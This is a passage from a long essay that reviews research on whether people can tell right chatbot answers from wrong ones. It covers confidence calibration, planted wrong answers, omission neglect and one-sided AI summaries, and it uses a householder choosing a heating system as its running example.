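### How much newer models could tell their users

GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 are several generations old, so the gap that Steyvers and colleagues measured may have changed. The models' side of it has changed less than one might expect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews measurements of how well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on realistic factual questions, and reports an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85.

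It also calculates how many right answers a model with such an AUC would have to withhold to reduce its error rate. A model that gets 75 of 100 questions right and has an AUC of 0.71 could cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, but these would include 52% of its right ones. It would then give about 36 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and leave 62 questions unanswered. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of its right answers. A user who could read the model's confidence perfectly would face the same tradeoff.

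A user can also ask the chatbot how sure it is. Moore's preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), found that current models on average state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, as people tend to. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. Two stated their confidence more accurately than the human tester did, but several did worse than someone who guessed and gave the true odds of being right would have done. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones, so a user can't assume that the most capable chatbot will be right 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure.

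There is some doubt about what such statements measure. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gave models the option of declining to answer. In nearly every combination of model and question set, their stated confidence was better at predicting whether they would decline than whether they were right. Probabilities taken from inside the models predicted both about equally well. One model, Gemma 4 31B, reported 100% confidence in 98.6% of its responses to a set of academic questions, so its stated confidence was of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones.

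### Whether the question seems hard

People also use a chatbot's answer to one question to judge how well it will answer others. If it explains a mortgage well, someone may trust it on pensions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function, which maps what a person has seen a model do on one question to their belief about whether it will get another right.

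Researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and moral reasoning. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. Seeing a model correctly answer a question about a television sitcom, for example, shouldn't affect anyone's opinion of its arithmetic.

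When people did change their minds, they did so in predictable ways. BERT, a small language model trained on these judgments, predicted which pairs would change a person's estimate with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT predicted that people were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%).

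Regular inferences can still be wrong, and Vafa and colleagues give an example in which a stronger model serves its user worse. Two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user who realizes that the first model can do only arithmetic will ask it only arithmetic questions, and every answer will be right. If he sees the second model succeed and decides that it is good at mathematics, he will ask it all three kinds of question. If he asks equal numbers of each, a third of the answers will be wrong, although the second model is at least as good as the first on every question. He will also get twice as many right answers as he did from the first model, so whether he is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

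The researchers therefore scored eight models under several penalties for wrong answers, comparing the beliefs people would form about the models with how the models did. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4, then the strongest model, scored highest at 0.569. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it might for someone who acts only when he is 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest at 0.379, and the tiny Alpaca scored highest at 0.392. That gap is very small for a sample of 500 pairs of questions, and the researchers used BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs.

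The low scores for all eight models seem more important than their order. At that weighting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would have doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. Scores just under 0.4 mean that people would have given the model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. For strong and weak models alike, seeing one earlier answer did little to help people predict where the model would fail.

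The calculus example works because a student who can do multivariable calculus can nearly always do the easier kind. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people reason this way about AI in general, and expect tasks that are hard for people to be hard for AI. They call this human projection. Someone who does this should think much less of an AI after it fails an easy question, and much more of it after it answers a hard one.

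A test of this idea used 414 school mathematics problems and measured each one's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for people, and its successes had no correlation with human difficulty. Then 222 participants predicted how a randomly chosen person would do on a problem, and 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. Both groups expected less success on harder problems. The slope was 0.65 for predictions about a person and 0.32 for predictions about ChatGPT, so people adjusted for the difference between ChatGPT and a person, but only about half as much as they should have. They also revised their expectations after seeing a success or a failure, in the way the theory predicts.

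Experience might correct this. In another experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and after each one they learned whether their choice had succeeded. Each problem was blue or green. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI.

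Half the participants saw an AI that had a name and typed out its answers as a chatbot does. The other half saw the same AI presented as a neutral "black box". At the end, 34% of the chatbot group chose the AI for both colours and 55% found the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% of the black-box group. The difference is plausible, but each group had fewer than 60 people, and the researchers had picked the success rates to make overuse as likely as possible. Overusing the AI also made only a small difference to the expected score. On ten problems of each colour, using the AI throughout solves 13.2 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy and 10.1 for never using the AI.

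People can also make the opposite mistake and give up on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions on the website ParentData. Dewey is right most of the time, but it sometimes misreads a question and answers a different one. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where in the car to install the seat and an answer about the best brand of baby food are both useless, but no person would make the second mistake. The researchers paired real mistakes like these that parents had rated as equally useless, then showed about 900 current or expecting parents either the more understandable mistakes or the stranger ones.

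The strange mistakes reduced people's belief in Dewey's accuracy by 80% more, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) went on to use the chatbot. The evidence for an effect on use is much weaker than the evidence for effects on belief and choice of link.

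### Manner and source

A more conversational style can also raise people's trust in a chatbot's information, even when it is false, according to an experiment McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. However, in a study of 606 participants, Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, found that neither human-like wording nor displayed uncertainty significantly changed trust. Their result for displayed uncertainty differs from that of Steyvers and colleagues, perhaps because trust in a chatbot is broader than confidence in one of its answers.

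Who readers think wrote a text can affect how they judge it, even when the style is identical. In *Label Over Logic?* (January 2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that something must be right because it is traditional. Some participants were told that a human had written the comments, some that an AI had, and some that one had written them with help from the other. A last group saw no label. All the comments came from people working with AI assistance.

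The labels made no difference to ratings of the sound comments, which averaged 3.84. The fallacious ones were another matter:

| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

People rated fallacious comments only about half a point below sound ones when the comments had a human label, but about 1.3 points below when they had an AI label. The AI label made people better at telling the two apart. If it had merely made them suspicious, they would have rated sound comments lower too. Participants who saw the "human" or "human with AI assistance" labels finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less carefully. Oddly, the group with no label did as well as the group with the AI label, though most people would presumably assume that a person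 had written an unlabelled comment.

Nahar and colleagues put the same comments to three AI models, whose ratings hardly changed with the label. These results support their view that source bias is mainly a human weakness. But readers who saw the AI label still separated good reasoning from bad about as well as the best of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash (a difference of 1.24 points), and better than GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 (about 0.7 each). This is mildly encouraging, because chatbot users normally know they are reading a machine's work. However, the evidence concerns faults that a careful reader can find in the text itself, and a false statement about radiators contains no such fault.

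### Whether relying on cues is unreasonable

With people, most of these cues work. An installer who can explain in detail why a house needs larger radiators has usually learned about heating, because it is hard to produce such an explanation otherwise. Suppose installers are right 70% of the time, and give a detailed explanation in 80% of the cases where they are right and 20% of those where they are wrong. After a detailed explanation, the chance that the installer is right is

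(0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.90

If a chatbot is also right 70% of the time but gives a detailed explanation with every answer, the chance that an explained answer is right stays at 70%. A householder who judges the chatbot as he would the installer ends up 20 points too confident. His reasoning is valid, but it assumes that a detailed explanation makes an answer more likely to be right, which used to be true.

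In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus reviews the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argues that chatbots present a new kind of challenge. Dreyfuss and Raux are fairly forgiving of people who judge an AI by what they know about other people. An AI's performance is hard to predict, particularly for someone with little experience of it, and knowledge of other people is a natural place to start. Companies also encourage the comparison by designing chatbots to seem human.

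I would be harder on some cues than on others, if the question is which ones a user should drop.

Paying attention to expressed doubt is sensible, and people did it well when the text contained any. Length is a much less useful cue, and readers in Steyvers's experiment would have lost nothing by ignoring it. What humans find difficult is a reasonable first guess at what an unfamiliar system will get wrong, but a poor one after 60 results that contradict it.

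The householder could also ignore the cues and start from how often the chatbot is right on similar questions. That wouldn't tell him which answers to doubt, but it would stop a confident paragraph from adding 20 points to his estimate. To learn the rate, though, he needs to see results, and he may never get a clear one, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux's participants got one after every decision.

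## Whether people notice false answers

When a chatbot is wrong about the householder's radiators, its wording probably won't reveal the mistake. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) scored 5,620 responses from five models whose weights anyone can download, and 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Judging the answers only by whether they sounded doubtful would have given an AUC of 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. To catch the error, the householder has to notice that it conflicts with something he knows or can work out. Researchers measure how often people catch such errors by planting wrong answers.

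### Planted answers to reasoning problems

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people notice an AI's false answers in three experiments with 1,372 participants. Each participant got seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

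Participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short, confident explanation.

In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 121 of the 359 participants had no chatbot. The other 238 had one and opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Participants without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with one answered 71.0% correctly on questions where the chatbot was set to give the correct answer, and 31.5% on questions where it was set to give a wrong one.

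The 79.8% overstates the harm, because many people would have given the planted answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the wrong advice's effect, although it includes questions on which participants never opened the chat. If the advice affected only the questions on which they did, it lowered accuracy on those by about 27 percentage points. That is a lot for questions people can check in their heads, for example by adding up the prices to see that the ball doesn't cost 10 cents.

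Across all three experiments, participants who consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer adopted that answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave call the first outcome "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. But the scoring is based only on participants' answers, so someone who thinks hard and reaches the same wrong answer independently is also counted as having surrendered.

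Access to the chatbot also raised participants' confidence in their answers, from 65.3% to 77.0%. Some increase was justified, because the right advice helped more than the wrong advice hurt, and average accuracy rose from about 46% to 51%. But confidence rose twice as much as accuracy, and it didn't fall significantly among participants who happened to get more wrong advice. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each question, and their ratings were about the same whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong.

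People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept wrong answers. For each standard deviation of extra trust, the odds of adopting a wrong answer rather than correcting it were 4.4 times as high. The odds were lower for people who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test (0.37 times as high per standard deviation) or on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking (0.46 times as high). People who reason well may have been able to solve the problems themselves. That would help them less with a question about radiators, where the answer depends on facts they don't have.

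### Pay and feedback

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. When they consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they corrected it 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than people without a time limit.

The third experiment, with 450 people recruited online, tested a way to make participants more careful. About half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also rejected less of the right advice, 7.8% compared with 12.4%. So they became better at telling good advice from bad, rather than more suspicious of all of it.

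The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. The paid group also did much better on the one question that everyone answered without the chatbot (64.2% right, compared with 42.4%), so both probably made people work harder. The feedback showed the paid group that the chatbot was often wrong, which a householder with a new heating system might not learn for years. Even so, they followed more than half of the wrong advice.

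### Questions chosen because the AI gets them wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied another way to avoid a false answer, which is to give no answer. They asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film and the vehicle a character drives. They chose details that people rarely write about online, and StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got them wrong. Participants could decline any question.

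The table shows the results when no money was at stake. In the first four experiments, participants chose whether to see the AI's answer, and in the last one it appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
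| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

In the second experiment, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it. (Having to give these ratings may have encouraged people to guess, which would explain why fewer of them declined.)

With the AI, the share of right answers fell by about two-thirds, so many participants must have given a wrong answer to a question they could have got right alone. If people had used the AI only when they had no idea, wrong answers would have replaced the blanks and the share of right answers would have stayed about the same.

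In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. Answering therefore made money on average only if the chance of being right was above 50%. In the third experiment, which reminded participants of the terms at every question, those with the AI consulted it less often when money was at stake (4.5 times in six questions, compared with 5.3 when it was not). They declined 8% of the time, got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost an average of 6 cents per question. Those without the AI declined 41% of the time, got 27% right, and lost about half a cent per question.

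Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable, but the participants didn't know that. In July 2026, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed on the vehicle but were often right about the rest. Someone used to such models could reasonably have expected the AI to be right more than half the time, and would then have done best to follow it even with money at stake.

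The experiments tested only cases in which the AI was wrong, so anyone who trusted it would make a mistake. The results therefore can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, or whether people should stop relying on it. They can show whether people check its answers for themselves. Few participants held back from answering once a wrong answer was on the screen, including many who could have remembered the right one. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

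### Something to check against

People do much better when they have the facts in front of them and are looking for mistakes. For *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), Zhu, Zhong and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they judged sentences that a small AI model had written about photographs. Participants looked at each photograph for six seconds, knowing they would judge a description of it. They then read a sentence one word at a time and said whether it matched. Half of the 120 sentences were false.

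Participants correctly judged 84.3% of all the sentences, true and false. They caught between 86% and 91% of the false ones, depending on whether the mistake concerned an object, a property or a relation between objects. The average, weighted by the number of each kind, is about 88%, which implies that participants accepted only about 80% of the true sentences. They caught most of the errors partly because they readily rejected sentences, as people might well do when half of what they read is false.

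In the recordings, participants' brains responded more strongly to false words they caught than to true words, within about a fifth of a second. False words they missed did not produce this stronger early response. People who miss an error may therefore never register that anything is odd, rather than noticing it and deciding to let it pass. However, these are averages over a small group, and a sentence about a photograph is much easier to check than one about a heating system.

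The form of the evidence also affects how well people notice false answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a full document, a selection of passages from it, or an AI's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. With the passages, people worked faster than with the full document and did about as well. They also worked quickly with the explanation, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate.

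### Small errors, large errors and warnings

When people have no photograph or document to check an answer against, they have to compare it with what they already know. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of answers to general questions. Each person saw six true answers, six with minor errors and six with major ones, all written by GPT-3.5. One question was what colour the sun is when viewed from space. The true answer was white, the minor error was pale violet, and the major error was neon green, described as a secret kept by space agencies.

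Participants identified 48% of the major errors and 25% of the minor ones. These rates are low, given that their task was to judge accuracy and that the major errors were much more absurd than anything a current chatbot would normally say about heating.

About half of the participants also saw a warning that the answers might be inaccurate. Those who saw it identified 57% of the major errors but only 32% of the minor ones. They rated the true answers no lower than the other participants did (4.00 out of 5, compared with 3.98), so the warning made people slightly better at telling true answers from false ones, not just warier of all the answers.

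A similar warning made no difference in a trial with 186 medical students (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*). The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three cases, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. They switched diagnoses 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. This doesn't really contradict the earlier result. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so the advice contained no clear error to find, and the students were already giving it little weight.

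Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin conclude in their review of this research, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), that general warnings have weak and mixed effects. Specific information looks more promising. In one experiment they cite, people caught more of an AI's errors after reading about where it tended to fail. A householder who learned that chatbots often get radiator sizes wrong would know which sentence to check, whereas a general warning applies equally to every sentence.

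Blanchard and colleagues also point out that people usually use a chatbot to get something done, not to assess its accuracy. Participants in the studies of photographs and of the sun's colour only had to judge whether statements were true. The studies' results therefore probably overestimate how often a householder planning a new heating system would notice an error.

### Knowledge of the subject

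Knowing something about the question helps people notice false answers, but less than one might hope. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked undergraduates questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed some of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, whether or not it was true.

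In two experiments, 251 students first talked with an assistant about a question they had answered with high confidence. When the assistant disagreed, it changed the student's mind 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On the question each student was least sure about, there was no clear difference. In the first experiment, students adopted the assistant's answer to that question 76% of the time when it was true and 82% when it was false, a difference that could be due to chance.

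In another experiment, the assistant argued against the correct answer each student was most sure of. The students had been 95% sure on average, but 42% of them changed to the wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a one-line message that stated the wrong answer without argument. A conversation can supply reasons for a wrong answer, and a person who knows the right answer may not know why those reasons are wrong.

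False answers can mislead experts too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI literacy worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and most did. Those whose version contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version had none. The trial had no comparison group of novices, so it doesn't show how many errors the physicians' expertise helped them catch.

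Knowing about chatbots is a separate kind of expertise. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who knew more about chatbots did better on questions that a chatbot had answered wrongly. People who trusted chatbots more did worse on those questions, which agrees with Shaw and Nave's finding. But they did better when the chatbot was right, so trusting it less might not leave them better off.

### When suspicion pays

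Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an assistant picks the right one with probability a. A person who always accepts its answer is right with probability a. Another person rejects a share h of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones, and gives the other answer instead. Each wrong answer she rejects becomes a right one, and each right answer she rejects becomes a wrong one, so her accuracy is

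a + (1 − a)h − af

This is higher than a only if (1 − a)h is greater than af, or

h/f > a/(1 − a)

Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and a user rejects 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, she corrects 4 of the 10 wrong ones but replaces 9 of the 90 right ones with wrong answers, so her accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. This happens even though she is four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, because right answers are nine times as common.

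Even Ann, who rejected 16 of 20 wrong answers and 8 of 80 right ones in the earlier example, would soon reach this point. With two-option questions, those rejections would raise her accuracy from 80% to 88%. If the chatbot improved to 90% and she kept rejecting the same shares of wrong and right answers, she would correct 8 wrong answers but replace 9 right ones with wrong ones. She would then be right 89% of the time, slightly below the 90% she would get by accepting every answer.

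Setting the two sides of the condition equal gives a break-even accuracy of h/(h + f). Above this accuracy, rejecting the assistant's answers does more harm than good. The experiments above give a rough idea of where the break-even point lies.

| Situation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 20% | 7% | 73% |
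| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, no pay or feedback | 20% | 12% | 62% |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, pay and feedback | 42% | 8% | 84% |
| Jones and colleagues, question the student felt sure about | 43% | 16% | 73% |
| Jones and colleagues, question the student felt least sure about | 18% | 24% | 43% |
| Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, photograph just seen | 88% | 20% | 81% |

Shaw and Nave's questions were open-ended, so rejecting a wrong answer helped only if the participant then found the right one. Counting only successful corrections lowers the break-even point for the group with pay and feedback from 84% to about 83%.

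The figures from Jones and colleagues cover only cases where the assistant disagreed with the student, and an assistant is less reliable in those cases than overall. If an assistant is right 90% of the time and a person 70%, and their mistakes are independent, then only the assistant is right 27% of the time and only the person is right 7% of the time, so the assistant is right in only 79% of their disagreements. Someone who knows the subject therefore has more reason to stand by his own answer than he would if the assistant were right in 90% of their disagreements.

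People might also reject fewer answers if they knew that an assistant was usually right. In all these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a good chatbot's would be. With a better chatbot, a sensible person would reject an answer only when she was very sure it was wrong. She would then reject fewer right answers but also catch fewer wrong ones.

The required ratio of h to f rises quickly as models improve, from 9 for a model that is right 90% of the time to 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. At 99%, someone who catches half of the wrong answers meets that ratio only if they reject no more than about one right answer in 200. Detection may also get harder, since more accurate models tended to write explanations that made their wrong answers harder to catch.

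The householder could also check a suspicious answer instead of rejecting it. If the answer turned out to be right, he would lose only the price of the check. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer about his radiators would cost £2,000, and that an installer would charge £200 to settle the question. If he suspected 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, he would suspect 13 of every 100 answers from the 90% assistant, and 4 of those would be wrong. Checking all 13 would cost £2,600 and save £8,000. If the assistant were right 99% of the time and he suspected the same proportions, he would have to check 103 answers in 1,000 to catch 4 wrong ones. The checks would cost £20,600 and still save only £8,000.

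## Whether people notice what is left out

A householder who suspects that a chatbot's statement is false can have it checked, but an omission gives him no statement to check. Whether he notices the omission depends largely on whether the chatbot mentions it. An omission is announced if the chatbot answers his question about price and bills but adds that it hasn't considered whether his radiators are large enough. He then knows to ask about the radiators, even though he doesn't yet know the answer. The omission is silent if nothing in the answer points to the radiators. People respond strongly to some announced omissions and hardly at all to silent ones, so results about announced omissions shouldn't be taken as evidence about silent ones.

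### Half of the arguments

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, tested silent omission on 1,261 people in the United States. Everyone read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could stay where it was and hope for rain, or merge with another school. A control group of 252 read a version with three points for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The rest read only the neutral point and the three for one side, and the article gave no sign that there were others.

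Participants rated whether the information was sufficient, relevant and trustworthy enough to understand the situation. People who had read half of the arguments gave the same average rating, to two decimal places, as people who had read all of them. The two groups also felt equally competent to decide.

| Version of the article | Felt competent to decide (0 to 1) | Recommended merging | Share of others expected to agree |
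|---|---|---|---|
| All seven points | 0.81 | 55% | 62% |
| Points for merging only | 0.81 | about 88% | 68% |
| Points for staying separate only | 0.80 | about 23% | 65% |

People who had read one side were also more confident in their recommendation, at 0.71 compared with 0.65 in the control group.

We would expect this extra confidence from readers who took the four points as a fair sample. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that merging is the better choice, and each argument for it doubles the odds while each argument against it halves them. All six arguments together leave the odds even. The three for merging alone raise them to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. But if the reader knew that the writer meant to present only the case for merging, and could have found three arguments for it whether or not merging was better, he should have stayed at 50%. A reader who moved to 89% because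 he thought the sample was fair would be mistaken about how the writer chose the arguments, and checking the arguments wouldn't reveal that mistake.

Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge the objection that participants had no way of knowing that anything was missing, but reply that people are often in this position outside the laboratory. Participants did have one clue, since it is odd for a hard decision to have arguments on only one side. When asked how far they still had questions about the school, every group averaged near the middle of the scale, including those who had read everything. Participants therefore felt that they still had some questions, but this feeling didn't vary with what was missing, so it couldn't help them detect an omission.

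Half of the people who had read only one side then read a second article with the missing arguments. The researchers expected them to stick to their first recommendation, and about two-thirds did. But enough of the others switched that 52% of the whole group now favoured merging, close to the control group's 55%. These readers' confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.67.

So the omission did little lasting damage once someone supplied the missing half of the information. This may not hold when people already have strong opinions. Gehlbach and colleagues contrast their result with a well-known older experiment on capital punishment, in which people's views did not converge after they saw the same evidence. Someone who has never thought about heat pumps would probably respond more like the readers of the school article, provided he hears about the radiators before he signs the contract.

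Consumer researchers call this insensitivity to missing information "omission neglect". *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022) reviews their work and describes people who form strong opinions of a product from a handful of its features. Experts in a type of product and people who settled on their criteria before reading the description are more likely to notice what is missing, because they have a list in mind to compare the description with.

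In these studies, researchers often infer what people noticed from how they rated the product. In one experiment by Mantel and colleagues, 39 students read about a pen with four good features. Students the researchers had put in a cheerful mood were less inclined to buy it than the others (3.8 versus 5.0 on a seven-point scale), and the researchers took this as a sign that the cheerful students had noticed what was missing. That is possible, but the lower rating could have other causes, and the sample was small.

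### When people know that something is missing

*Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater, 2024) reports three experiments on omissions that people are told about. In the first, 1,811 people imagined choosing a restaurant with friends. Some saw a page from the review site Yelp, some heard a recorded phone call between a customer and the restaurant, and some got both. The restaurant's official hygiene grade was A, B, C or missing. On the page, a dash or the words "Not Reported by Owner" marked a missing grade. In the call, the host said either that the restaurant had no grade or that he wasn't prepared to share it.

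When the grade was missing, people who heard the call were much less willing to eat there than people who saw the Yelp page. They were also more likely to remember that the grade was missing, and to mention it when they explained their choice. They were even less willing to eat there if the host paused before refusing. The effect was weaker when people both heard the call and saw the Yelp page.

Some of this difference may have come from the wording, because a refusal to share a grade sounds worse than a dash. The wording differed less in the later experiments. In the second, 905 people saw the Yelp page, heard a recording of someone talking to Google Assistant, or read the same exchange as a chat. Again, people in both conversational groups were less willing to eat at the restaurant when the grade was missing, and the recording had a larger effect than the written chat. In the third, 801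 people considered hiring a dog walker. The screen and the recording used the same sentence to say that he had not enabled customer references. People who heard it were less likely to hire him and more likely to remember that the references were missing.

Gurney and colleagues attribute this to how people interpret conversation. Listeners habitually ask why a speaker said one thing rather than another, but they are less likely to ask why a cell in a table is blank.

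All three experiments alerted participants to the gap, so they don't show that people are good at noticing omissions when they talk to a chatbot. The host's refusal makes sense only if somebody had asked about hygiene, but a householder who has never thought about radiators won't ask about them. The participants also listened to or read scripted exchanges rather than having their own conversations. The researchers collected the data in June 2017, March 2019 and September 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so the experiments can't show how people react to an assistant that answers fluently on almost any subject.

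Outside conversation, people often respond too weakly even to gaps in information that they could easily see. According to the theory of unravelling, buyers should assume the worst when a seller says nothing about quality. Gurney and colleagues review the economic evidence and find that one stylised laboratory experiment and one analysis of market data supported this prediction, but most studies did not.

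Their main counterexample comes from the cinema. Studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first, which is usually a sign that the film is bad. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found that such films did significantly better at the box office than films of similar quality that critics had reviewed, typically without enthusiasm. Anyone looking for a review could have discovered that there were none, but nobody announced it, and audiences apparently didn't fully infer that the film was likely to be bad.

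People can also notice that information is missing and still fail to make a sensible guess about it. In another experiment that Gurney and colleagues describe, shoppers comparing refrigerators sometimes knew only their capacity, and they didn't infer that a larger refrigerator would have more shelf space. Similarly, a householder who learns that nobody has checked his radiators may not realise that small radiators would also raise his bills.

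### One-sided search summaries

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, studied omission in AI-written text. They showed 2,004 American adults an imitation page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results, four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral. For most participants, the page also included a 100-word summary of those results, which GPT-4o had written under instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

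People who saw the benefit version rated the product or practice 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who saw the harm version rated it 0.40 points lower. Each change is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is modest, but it came from a single short text. The harm summaries also moved people's intentions and their views on regulation by about a third of a point. The benefit summaries had no clear effect on either.

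Some of these summaries were inaccurate, and the researchers corrected false claims afterwards. But inaccuracy can't easily explain the results, because the summaries drew only on the twelve search results, which the group without a summary also saw. The summaries changed people's minds by selecting and emphasising material already on the page.

In the experiment, the arguments that the summary left out were only a few lines away, which is not normally the case with a chatbot. Participants with a summary spent about as long on the page as those without one, and the summary still influenced them. The benefit summaries had more effect on people who knew little about the subject, but the harm summaries did not show this pattern.

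The researchers did not ask whether people noticed the slant, and someone can notice a slant and still be swayed by it. People trusted the two kinds of summary equally, but both were equally one-sided, so this is little evidence of whether they noticed. The experiment would have needed a balanced summary for comparison to find out whether people trust one-sided summaries less.

### Clinicians who check AI-written text

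Detection can be measured more directly in medicine, because an AI-written medical note can be compared with its source. Doctors now use programs that listen to a consultation and draft the record. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review of nearly 13,000 AI-written sentences in which clinicians found an omission rate of 3.45% and an invented-content rate of 1.47%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three other audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

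The available comparison doesn't support the suggestion in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* that clinicians may miss omissions more often than false statements. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

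The physicians had at most 80 chances to catch an error, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of error. Physicians know what a reply to a patient ought to contain, which should help them notice omissions in particular, but they still missed most of them.

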